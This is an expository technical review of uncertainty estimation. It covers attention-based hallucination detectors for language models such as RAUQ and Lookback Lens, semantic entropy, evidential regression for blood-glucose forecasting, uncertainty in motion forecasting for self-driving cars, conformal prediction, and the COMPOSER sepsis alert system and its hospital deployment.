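RAUQ first looks at the middle third of the model's layers. In each layer it picks the head that gives the previous token the most weight, on average over the answer. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $p_i$, the chosen head's weight on the previous token $a_{i,i-1}$, and the confidence in that previous token:

$$c_1=p_1,\qquad c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1},\qquad u=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln c_i .$$

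The layer's uncertainty $u$ is an average over the $N$ tokens of the answer, and RAUQ reports the highest value from any layer. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Here is a three-token answer with two possible weights at the last token:

| | First token | Second token | Third token, weight kept | Third token, weight drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
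| Weight on previous token | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The drop raises the uncertainty of the whole answer from 0.28 to 0.61, although the token probabilities are the same.

These confidences are not probabilities of being right. If the model is certain of every token and the weight on the previous token is always 0.5, the confidence still falls from 1 to 0.6 to 0.44, and eventually to 0.33. A longer answer therefore looks less certain than a short one even when the model is certain of every token in both.

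### What attention adds to token probabilities

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their method on nine models and twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations, and compared it with 15 other methods. Their main score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as they discard the answers a method rates most uncertain, up to half of the total. The score is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding them in the best possible order.

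Perplexity, which uses only the average log-probability of the tokens, is the most informative comparison because RAUQ ranks answers the same way when $\alpha=1$. The table also gives separate results for MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and includes semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

| Model | RAUQ, all | Perplexity, all | Semantic entropy, all | RAUQ, medical | Perplexity, medical | Semantic entropy, medical |
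|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.073 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.397 | 0.083 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.026 |

RAUQ had the best average for all four models, but plain perplexity beat it on the medical questions every time. RAUQ's overall advantage was also small when measured by mean AUROC for telling good answers from bad ones, at 0.716 against 0.710 for perplexity. Some of the scores also look unstable. On news summaries by Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ scored 0.452 in the main results but 0.157 and 0.189 in two of the paper's other tables, for what appears to be the same method.

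Removing the attention weight from the formula lowered Llama's average from 0.413 to 0.330, so attention does contribute something. The weights themselves may not be essential, though, because replacing them with a gradient-based importance score lowered performance by only 0.004 on the seven datasets where the team tried it.

For models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, the team replaced the token probability with an entropy-based score and set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which leaves the attention term with a coefficient of only 0.1. RAUQ averaged 0.379 on two such models, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy, which doesn't use attention.

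The method's clearest advantage is that it adds little computing time. An answer took 1.17 seconds with RAUQ and 1.16 without it, a reported increase of 0.3%. With semantic entropy, an answer took 6.40 seconds, or 450% more.

### Attention to the source text

When a model summarises a document, another signal is how much it attends to the document compared with its own words. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a ratio for each attention head. If the document's tokens receive an average weight of 0.002 and the model's own tokens 0.006, the ratio is 0.002/0.008, or 0.25. A logistic regression trained on labelled passages then combines the ratios from all the heads.

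With the boundaries of each passage given, this detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions and 0.89 on summaries. In practice, nobody marks these boundaries in advance. When the detector processed eight tokens at a time and was trained on one task and tested on the other, its AUROC was only 0.66.

Later tests confirmed that the learned pattern transfers badly. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on nine datasets and tested it on a tenth. Its average score on their measure was 0.166, compared with 0.495 when it was trained on the same dataset. RAUQ, which is not trained on labels, scored 0.432. A detector trained on a hospital's own documents might therefore beat RAUQ on those documents but do much worse when the hospital adds a new kind.

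Moving to a new model is harder still. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found a correlation of 0.04 for one hallucinated token. Head 13 in layer 30 may respond to errors in one model and do something unrelated in the other. On models it wasn't trained on, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance, while token probabilities alone reached 0.598.

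The LEMON detector treats the attention heads within a layer as interchangeable, so it cannot depend on their numbering. It reached 0.694 on the unseen models. On two further datasets and ten target models, it averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. So different models share some of the signal, but reading it requires a trained network that processes all the heads together.

The direction of the signal can also vary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that most models attend increasingly to the text they have already generated as a summary gets longer, and links this to more hallucination. A Mistral model's attention did not shift this way.

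van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, instead measures how concentrated each head's attention is, which amounts to reversing its entropy and correcting for the number of tokens. A trained combination of these values reached an AUROC of 0.78 on questions that require several facts, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, a figure taken from another paper. This does not contradict the weak result for attention entropy described earlier, which came from averaging the heads in one layer. A trained detector can give some heads positive and others negative importance. Removing the 50 most important heads did not reduce its accuracy on trivia questions, so the information is spread widely.

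### Clinical summaries

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses attention to check summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. For each generated token, the method averages attention over all layers and heads, then records the total weight on the source sentence that receives the most. A low average of these weights across a statement suggests that the source does not support it.

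Using attention weights to find unsupported statements gave an AUROC of 0.77 with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model. With Qwen3-8B, a general model, the AUROC was 0.59, even after Yan and colleagues chose the best of several ways to combine the tokens. Comparing the text of each statement with the source, without attention weights, gave 0.76 and 0.70 respectively. Yan and colleagues credit medical training for the difference between the models, but they tested only one model of each kind, so other differences could explain it.

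Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's 3,000 statements raised the share of supported statements from 61.7% to 72.6%. These percentages imply that about 490 of the 600 withheld statements were not fully supported, so a clinician who checked them would usually find a real problem. But about 660 of the 1,150 statements that were not fully supported remained in the summaries. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged which statements were supported, and the team checked only 100 by hand.

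Statements traced to the right source sentences had an average attention score of only 0.021, so about 98% of the weight lay elsewhere, probably much of it on attention sinks. A model can also attend to the right sentence and still misreport it, for example by writing "pneumonia" after attending to "no sign of pneumonia". *AgenticSum* (2026) therefore uses attention to the source as one signal and checks separately whether the source supports each statement.

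*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reports a harder test, using 200 discharge summaries in which medical experts had marked the unsupported passages. Doctors wrote half of the summaries and a language model the other half. The table gives the AUROC for finding unsupported tokens with two medical language models.

| Method | Doctors' summaries | Model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.55 | 0.62–0.64 |
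| Semantic entropy | 0.58–0.64 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Reverse Probing | 0.88–0.89 | 0.88–0.94 |

The comparison puts RAUQ at a disadvantage because RAUQ is meant to score a model's own answer as the model writes it, whereas here the models read finished summaries by someone else. A doctor may also have added a true fact that was missing from the record, in which case a model has no reason to be uncertain about its own knowledge.

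Reverse Probing processes each summary twice, once with the patient's record and once without, and a classifier trained on the experts' labels compares the results. The classifier uses attention weights among other features, but the most consistently useful feature is the change in the logarithm of the output layer's normaliser, the counterpart of the number that an attention layer discards. The test sets had only about 20 summaries each, so the model-written set contained only around 23 unsupported passages.

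### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, needs no attention weights. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the method groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one answer, whereas token probabilities would be split between the two wordings.

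Sampled answers to multiple-choice questions are trivial to group. *Calibrated?* (2026) samples ten answers to each medical question and shuffles the options every time. If seven answers match one option and three match another, the entropy is 0.88 bits out of a possible 2, and the confidence is $1-0.88/2=0.56$. This score measures agreement between samples, so its calibration still needs checking.

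Semantic entropy looks much better in medical question answering than in the RAUQ experiments. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found it the strongest overall among methods based on output probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples, and *Calibrated?* describes it as the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions. Neither result is a comparison with RAUQ. The tasks also differ, since grouping long free-text answers by meaning is much harder than counting multiple-choice letters. The extra computation for ten short answers may be acceptable, but it was not for discharge summaries, where Xiao and colleagues needed seven to eight hours to process 100 with semantic entropy and under 20 minutes with Reverse Probing.

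### Closed models, long reasoning and repeated errors

Attention-based detectors need access to the model's internal weights. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not give customers this access, so a hospital that uses these models can compare sampled answers but cannot run RAUQ. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest reading the signals from an open model instead, but each model may contain information that the other lacks.

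Reading attention weights can slow down even an open model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues had to replace the usual fast attention routine with a slower one that exposes the weights. Their monitoring added 6–8% to the running time, little of it from the detector itself. A service that relies on the fast routine might therefore slow down by more than RAUQ's 0.3%.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer, whereas the RAUQ tests limited every output to 256 tokens. Based on its formula, RAUQ would probably work less well on longer outputs. With a weight of 0.5 on the previous token, the effect of one doubtful token on later confidences shrinks to 1% within five tokens. A wrong assumption early in a diagnosis would therefore barely affect the confidence of the conclusion, and averaging over thousands of tokens would weaken that effect further. On school mathematics problems, the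 closest test to long reasoning, at least one sampling method beat RAUQ with each of the four main models.

With both attention-based and sampling-based methods, the most serious limit is that a model can repeat something false it has learned with no sign of uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that half of the 20 answers RAUQ rated most certain were wrong, compared with 95% of the 20 it rated least certain. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, several of the strongest models tested, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave consistent answers across samples far more often than correct ones. Semantic entropy is zero if all ten sampled answers recommend the same drug, even if it is the wrong one.

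## Forecasting blood glucose and road traffic

A forecast of a quantity is nearly always off by some amount, so a model should express its uncertainty as the width of a range around its central forecast. A person with diabetes wants to know how low their glucose might fall in the next hour, and a self-driving car has to leave room for a vehicle that strays from its predicted path.

### Interval coverage

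Interval coverage is the share of measured values that fall inside the predicted range. A 90% range should contain the measured value in 90% of forecasts. If it contains only 70%, the range is too narrow and the model is overconfident.

Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as low. Suppose a model forecasts 85 mg/dL and its errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 5, 70 is three standard deviations below the forecast, and the chance of falling below it is about 0.1%. If the standard deviation is 15, the chance is about 16%, which gives the person a reason to eat something even though the central forecast is the same.

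Like calibration, coverage is an average. If lows follow 5% of forecasts, a model can reach 95% coverage and still miss every low. A model can also reach its target coverage with a fixed-width range that is too wide overnight and too narrow after meals. A useful test therefore also checks whether the range widens when errors grow.

### Evidential regression

Monte Carlo dropout gets a range from repeated runs of a network. Evidential regression, which Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Deep Evidential Regression*, needs one run. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for each forecast. The method assumes that the measured value $y$ follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance are themselves uncertain:

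$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\sigma^2/\nu),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta),$$

where $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse-gamma distribution. The central forecast is $\gamma$. The numbers $\nu$ and $\alpha$ act like counts of past measurements that support the mean and the variance, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The total variance has two parts:

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

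With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=300$ and $\nu=2$, these are 150 and 75. They add up to 225, which is a standard deviation of 15.

Averaging over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ turns the forecast into a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Training raises the probability this distribution gives to the measured values. It also applies a penalty, $|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, which pushes the counts down where the forecast is wrong.

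### The glucose study

In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) compared the two methods on records from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. Each person wore a glucose sensor for at least two weeks, and the data have one reading every five minutes. The models used the previous three hours of glucose, insulin doses, carbohydrates and one other signal, such as heart rate, to forecast the next 30 or 60 minutes.

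The transformer was small, with two layers of four heads each. Tan and McBeth trained a plain version, one with Monte Carlo dropout and one with evidential outputs. They did the same with two kinds of recurrent network, and added Bayesian ridge regression as a linear baseline. They used the first 60% of each person's record for training and the last 20% for testing.

The table gives the results at 60 minutes with heart rate as the extra signal. Coverage error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over many range widths. The last column is the rank correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error.

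| Model | Average relative error | Lows detected | Coverage error | Width–error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 8.6% | 63% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.8% | 72% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Evidential outputs | 8.1% | 89% | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Ridge regression | 10.1% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The evidential transformer was the most accurate and had almost perfect coverage, but accuracy differed little between the three transformers. Between 88% and 89% of their forecasts fell in the zone that an international panel of diabetes experts considers free of clinical risk. At 30 minutes, about 97% of forecasts from all three fell in that zone, but the evidential transformer detected 94% of glucose lows, compared with 78% for the plain transformer.

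The plain transformer gives no range, so its alarms presumably depend on the central forecast alone, which missed more than a third of the lows an hour ahead. Tan and McBeth show some similar misses by the evidential model. In one, the central forecast rose away from 70 while the measured glucose had dropped below it, but a range of one standard deviation extended below 70. A longer plot for one patient marks three more lows that only the range would have caught. Each point in that plot averages all the forecasts for that time, including some made only minutes before, so the plot makes the hour-ahead warnings look better than they are.

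An alarm set to sound when the one-standard-deviation range touches 70 will sound whenever the risk of a low exceeds about 16%. Even with perfect coverage, about five in six alarms just above that risk would be false. The paper does not state which rule produced its detection rates. The rule matters because ridge regression, whose ranges were too wide, detected as many lows as the evidential transformer. The area under the precision–recall curve, which also accounts for false alarms, was 0.74 for ridge regression, 0.73 for the dropout transformer and 0.85 for the evidential one.

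The comparison puts Monte Carlo dropout at a disadvantage because Tan and McBeth took the spread of its runs as the whole range. This leaves out the noise in glucose itself, so the range was almost certain to be too narrow. Adding a constant noise variance, estimated on held-out data, would probably correct much of the shortfall in coverage. It would not improve the correlation of 0.29, because adding the same amount to every variance does not change their order.

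A fairer comparison would be with a network that outputs only a mean and a variance, as Kendall and Gal's did for images, because such a network can also widen its predicted range after a meal. Without that comparison, the study supports learning the width of the range from the data, but it does not show that the two extra outputs help.

All 25 patients also appear in the training data, so the coverage figures are for later days from the same patients. The predicted range might be too narrow for a new patient, or for one of these patients who has started a different insulin.

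### Objections to the epistemic part

Tan and McBeth used the total variance for their ranges. They criticise a glucose forecaster from 2023 for using only the epistemic part, which makes the range too narrow. The data also do not determine the epistemic part, which is a stronger reason not to rely on it.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) explain the problem in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. For a given $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the t-distribution depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+1/\nu)$. Many pairs therefore give exactly the same forecast. With $\gamma=85$ and $\alpha=3$:

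| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total | Chance of a value below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 405 | 202.5 | 22.5 | 225 | 13% |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 75 | 225 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 150 | 225 | 13% |

Every row fits any glucose reading equally well, yet the epistemic share rises from a tenth to two thirds, so the choice among rows depends on the penalty. Amini and colleagues' penalty favors a small $\nu$ and so a large epistemic share. Tan and McBeth replaced it with one that depends on $\beta$ instead of $\nu$. Their penalty favors a larger $\beta$ as long as $\beta$ stays below $\alpha$ times a reference value, which they set near the highest glucose in the data. Among equivalent forecasts, a larger $\beta$ goes with a larger $\nu$, so their penalty favors a smaller epistemic share.

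Even so, the epistemic output often rises where training data are missing. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the speed of learning, because large errors early in training push $\nu$ down quickly and it stays low where the network was slow to fit. They conclude that the output is a heuristic, and that its relative changes can be informative but its numerical values are not. The aleatoric estimate is also inaccurate. In their test, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the standard formula gave at most about 0.7.

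*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared evidential estimates with the spread among networks trained on 100 fresh samples of the data. The two differed considerably, especially where there were no data. In effect, the strength of the penalty fixes the total amount of uncertainty, which training distributes over the examples.

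An alarm often only needs to rank cases, and the objections allow for that. They also do little to weaken the glucose ranges, because the measured values constrain the total variance. But they do rule out telling a patient that more data would remove a third of the uncertainty.

### Several possible paths

A single forecast with a range around it suits glucose better than traffic. A car at a junction may go straight on or turn right, and the average of the two paths may run over the pavement. Motion forecasting models therefore output several paths, often six, each with a weight.

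Many of these models use attention to combine the recent movements of road users with a map. In HiVT, a transformer that several of the studies below use, each road user first attends to nearby traffic and lane segments, then to its own past, and finally to traffic further away. The Motion Transformer places a normal distribution around each path. As *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) sets out, the forecast for a position $z$ at a given moment is then

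$$p(z)=\sum_m \pi_m\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m),$$

where $\pi_m$ is the weight of path $m$, $\mu_m$ the position on it and $\Sigma_m$ the spread. These path weights describe what the vehicle may do. They are separate from the attention weights, which divide influence among the inputs.

Suppose a forecast gives a weight of 0.6 to a driver going straight on and 0.4 to turning right. Perhaps 40% of drivers in that position do turn right, and nobody can know more until this driver moves. Or perhaps the model splits the weight this way because it was trained on few such junctions. The weights sum to one even if the driver is about to make a U-turn, which is not among the forecast paths.

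The spread around each path is ambiguous in the same way. *DD-MDN* (2026), which forecasts where people will walk, trains its distributions so that the predicted areas contain the person as often as their stated probabilities imply. This targets aleatoric uncertainty. It can work well on familiar streets, but the training objective does not make the areas larger on unfamiliar ones.

Some forecasters do not treat the weights as probabilities. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) allows confidence scores that do not sum to one, on the grounds that the planner, which chooses the car's own movements, needs only their order. But the order is the same whether another car has a 51% or a 99% chance of pulling out, and a cautious planner should treat those cases differently.

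In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two sources of uncertainty by giving HiVT evidential outputs. The model predicts the path weights with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution of the cardiac surgery network to more than two outcomes. Its parameters again behave like counts, so larger counts in the same proportions mean more certainty about the same weights.

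Training probably does not make the counts reflect the amount of data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for a family of closely related training objectives, the ideal output does not depend on the number of training examples. In the most common version, the counts for a familiar input add up to the number of classes plus a constant the designers chose, so training on a million more junctions would not raise them. Shen and colleagues think these methods detect unfamiliar inputs rather than measure missing knowledge.

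### Unfamiliar roads and cities

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data, trained four transformers on most of them, and held back scenes with unusual road layouts for testing. The held-back roads were mostly long, straight corridors. A basic predictor with no map and no information about other traffic made slightly smaller errors there than on familiar layouts, so the roads were not harder in themselves.

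The table gives the distance between the true final position and the nearest of the six predicted ones. The weight penalty is the average of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the weight on the nearest path. This penalty is the difference between two scores in the study, and lower is better.

| Model | Error, familiar layouts | Error, held-back layouts | Weight penalty, familiar | Weight penalty, held-back |
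|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.53 m | 3.46 m | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 m | 4.56 m | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Wayformer | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Motion Transformer | 3.24 m | 3.49 m | 0.53 | 0.56 |

All four models made errors 8% to 37% larger on the unfamiliar layouts. AutoBot's error grew the most, but its penalty did not change, while the penalty for the other three rose only slightly. AutoBot's penalty in every part of the study matched the value that six equal weights would give, $(5/6)^2\approx0.694$, so its weights apparently carried no information.

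In another split, Navarro and colleagues held back the scenes with the greatest safety risk. The Motion Transformer's error rose by 11%, and the share of scenes in which a predicted path ran into another road user rose by 28%. The weight penalty, however, fell from 0.52 to 0.51. Path weights only rank the paths against one another, so a planner cannot use them to detect that all the paths have become less accurate. The spreads $\Sigma_m$ could show this, but the team did not score them. They also trained each model only once per split, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

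De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, asked whether a model can detect that a scene is unfamiliar. The test scenes in their main experiment included rain, sleet and snow, as well as two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. Two earlier methods that used ensembles of five networks had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and single networks did at least as well.

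Their own method hides the second half of the movement already observed and uses an added decoder to forecast it from the first half. The warning score is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the decoder's internal features would have to change to fit what happened. This score reached an AUROC of 0.71, while the forecasting loss reached only 0.51, so the useful signal came from the gradient rather than the forecast error.

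They tested HiVT by removing one kind of movement from its training data:

| Detector | Right turns | Left turns | High speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Density of training data in HiVT's features | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The second row is a measure of closeness to known data, the idea behind distance awareness, and it was hardly better than chance on turns. This supports the earlier worry that distance between learned features may be a poor indicator of what is unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) report better calibration from a distance-aware output layer, including in tests across locations. However, their network processes images of the scene without attention and also learns from traffic rules.

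An AUROC of 0.71 means that when a familiar scene is paired with one from a new city, the familiar scene gets the higher warning score 29% of the time. A car that used this score to decide when to hand over control would often do so on ordinary streets. The test also counts every scene from a new city as one that should trigger a warning, even if the forecast for it was accurate.

### What a narrow range costs

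If a predicted glucose range is too narrow, a person may get no warning of a low that can lead to convulsions or coma. But they have 30 to 60 minutes to measure again or eat, and the next reading arrives in five minutes. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary snack or some lost sleep, although people who get many may start to ignore the device. It is therefore better for the range to be somewhat too wide than too narrow.

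Motion forecasts reach at most about eight seconds ahead, according to *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025). A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds. If the range of predicted positions is too narrow, the planner may steer into space that another vehicle is about to occupy. A passenger who is not watching the road can hardly step in, so the fallback has to be automatic, such as slowing down or keeping a larger gap. With too wide a range, the car may brake for every remote possibility and be hit from behind or never get across a junction.

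The source of the uncertainty also matters on the road, despite the short time involved. If the uncertainty is about whether another driver intends to turn, slowing down for a second often resolves it, because by then the driver has either started to turn or carried on. If the model is wrong about how people drive in that city, another second of observation may not correct it, and the car needs a larger safety margin for the whole journey.

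A diabetic patient also has little time to react when an insulin pump acts on the forecast automatically, which is one of the uses Tan and McBeth have in mind. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove a dose it has already given, and the patient may be asleep.

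## Referring uncertain cases to clinicians

In a hospital, someone can usually take over when a model's prediction is uncertain, whereas an insulin pump may have to act while its user is asleep. An uncertainty estimate can therefore determine which predictions hospital staff use directly and which cases a clinician reviews first. Whether patients benefit depends on how well the estimate identifies the model's errors and on what the clinician does with those cases.

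### Predict, refer or order a test

Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong, and the hospital has time to review 200. If the 200 most uncertain cases include 60 of the errors, the other 800 contain 40, an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. If the uncertainty estimate is no better than chance, the 200 referrals contain about 20 errors, and the error rate among the other 800 stays at about 10%.

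The 5% error rate applies only to the patients left to the model. In the good case, the model is wrong about 60 of the 200 referred patients, or 30%. If clinicians are also wrong about 30% of them, perhaps because these cases are hard for clinicians too, the total is still 100 errors. If clinicians are wrong about 10%, the total falls to 60. *Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) describes a 2023 study that measured the combined performance of models and human experts in detecting dementia and depression from text. By referring about 15% of cases to the experts, the study's best model beat the previous best performance.

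If clinicians can review only a fixed number of cases, the uncertainty estimate only has to rank the patients. Otherwise the hospital needs a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a review. If an error is ten times as bad as a review, and a review always finds the right answer, referral is worthwhile for every patient whose prediction has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. The threshold should be lower where an error would do more harm, such as when a model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive.

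Another option is to order a test. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that recommends laboratory tests when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For each missing test $i$, it estimates the reduction in uncertainty $U-U_i$, where $U$ is the current uncertainty and $U_i$ is the uncertainty expected after the test. Starting with no laboratory results, as for a patient who has just arrived, the tool predicted almost as well with the 9.6% of results it selected as with all of them.

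### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which TRUECAM used to return sets of possible diagnoses for lung cancer slides, needs a trained model and $n$ further patients with known outcomes, called the calibration set. Each calibration patient gets a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, let $t$ be the score with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The set of possible outcomes for a new patient $x$ is

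$$C(x)=\{y:\ 1-p(y\mid x)\le t\},\qquad P\big(y_{\text{true}}\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

With 99 calibration patients and $\alpha=0.1$, $t$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new patient is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely, that patient's score has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true outcome. Gheiji and colleagues note that this guarantee holds for finite samples and does not require a particular probabilistic model. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the sets are larger.

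If $t$ is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, the set contains only survival. For a patient with a 40% risk, it contains both outcomes, which a hospital could treat as a reason to refer the case to a clinician.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have kidney disease, and the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 50 of them and for 850 of the other 900. Coverage is then 90% overall but only 50% for patients with kidney disease. Calibrating each group separately can fix this, but it requires identifying the group in advance and having enough patients from it.

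The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the patients left to the model. A set that contains both outcomes is always right. If 200 of the 1,000 sets contain both and overall coverage is 90%, all 100 errors fall among the other 800 patients, where the error rate is 12.5%.

After a distribution shift, new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose a method's prediction sets contain the true outcome for 93% of survivors and 40% of those who die. If the death rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, as in Ebrahim's sepsis records, coverage would fall from 90% to 83% even though the model had not changed.

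### How COMPOSER declines to predict

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system from the University of California San Diego that uses a conformal test to judge whether a patient is familiar enough for a prediction. Every hour, the system takes in vital signs, laboratory results and background data. It multiplies each measurement by $2/(1+e^{\alpha^2\delta/24})$, where $\delta$ is the measurement's age in hours and $\alpha$ is a learned constant for that variable (unrelated to the error rate above). With $\alpha=1$, a day-old value counts for 54% as much as a fresh one.

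This weighting looks a little like attention, but it depends only on a measurement's age, not on how the measurement relates to the rest of the record. The other parts of COMPOSER are feedforward networks, so the system does not use attention.

An encoder condenses the inputs into a vector $H$. COMPOSER compares this vector with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without, using the score

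$$\eta_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}.$$

A patient's score is high when their vector points in a different direction from most vectors in a reference set. If no more than 5% of the set scores at least as high as the new patient, the patient does not fit that set. If the patient fits neither of the two reference sets, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

The score adds up a patient's similarities to every case in the reference set, so it in effect measures closeness to the set's average direction. It could therefore reject a patient with an uncommon condition even if the set contains a few almost identical cases.

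Shashikumar and colleagues selected the reference patients by how complete their data were and how well the model predicted their outcomes. If the patients had been a random sample, the test would reject only about 5% of similar patients. That guarantee does not apply to patients selected this way, and COMPOSER withheld 14–25% of its hourly predictions.

The team tested COMPOSER on records from two American health systems. In intensive care, it made no prediction for 12–14% of the hours labelled as septic and 25–28% of the others, so it made predictions more often when an alarm was needed. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients received no prediction during any of their septic hours.

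At the second health system, an ordinary feedforward network would have raised about six false alarms an hour in a 20-bed intensive care unit, and COMPOSER fewer than one. The ordinary network also lacked the age weighting, so COMPOSER's ability to decline to predict may not explain the whole difference. The ordinary network's published figures are hard to reconcile. Sepsis was present in 3% of hours and the network's specificity was 67%, so at most about 9% of its alarms could be correct, but the paper reports 23%.

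Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that some could prompt further laboratory tests.

### The San Diego deployment

Two San Diego emergency departments switched on alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a high-risk patient, a warning appeared with the main factors behind the prediction, and the nurse could choose to notify a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 sepsis patients from before the change with 1,152 from the five months after it, and uses a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

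| Outcome | Before | Expected without alerts (95% interval) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |

The paper reports a 1.9-point reduction in deaths, from an expected 11.4% to 9.5%. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, well within chance for groups of this size. The rest of the effect depends on whether the statistical model correctly predicted that deaths would otherwise have risen. The change was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

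A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes over the same period. Both departments started using the alerts at the same time, so there was no control group. The team adjusted for season, patient volume and COVID-19, and knew of no other quality programme at the time. They acknowledge that introducing the alerts may itself have raised awareness of sepsis.

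The definition of sepsis is another problem because it required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If the alerts led staff to test and treat more mild infections, more mild cases would count as sepsis, and the death rate would fall without any lives being saved. The number of septic patients did rise, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though winter may explain this. The patients' organ-failure scores and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, which is some evidence against a shift toward milder cases.

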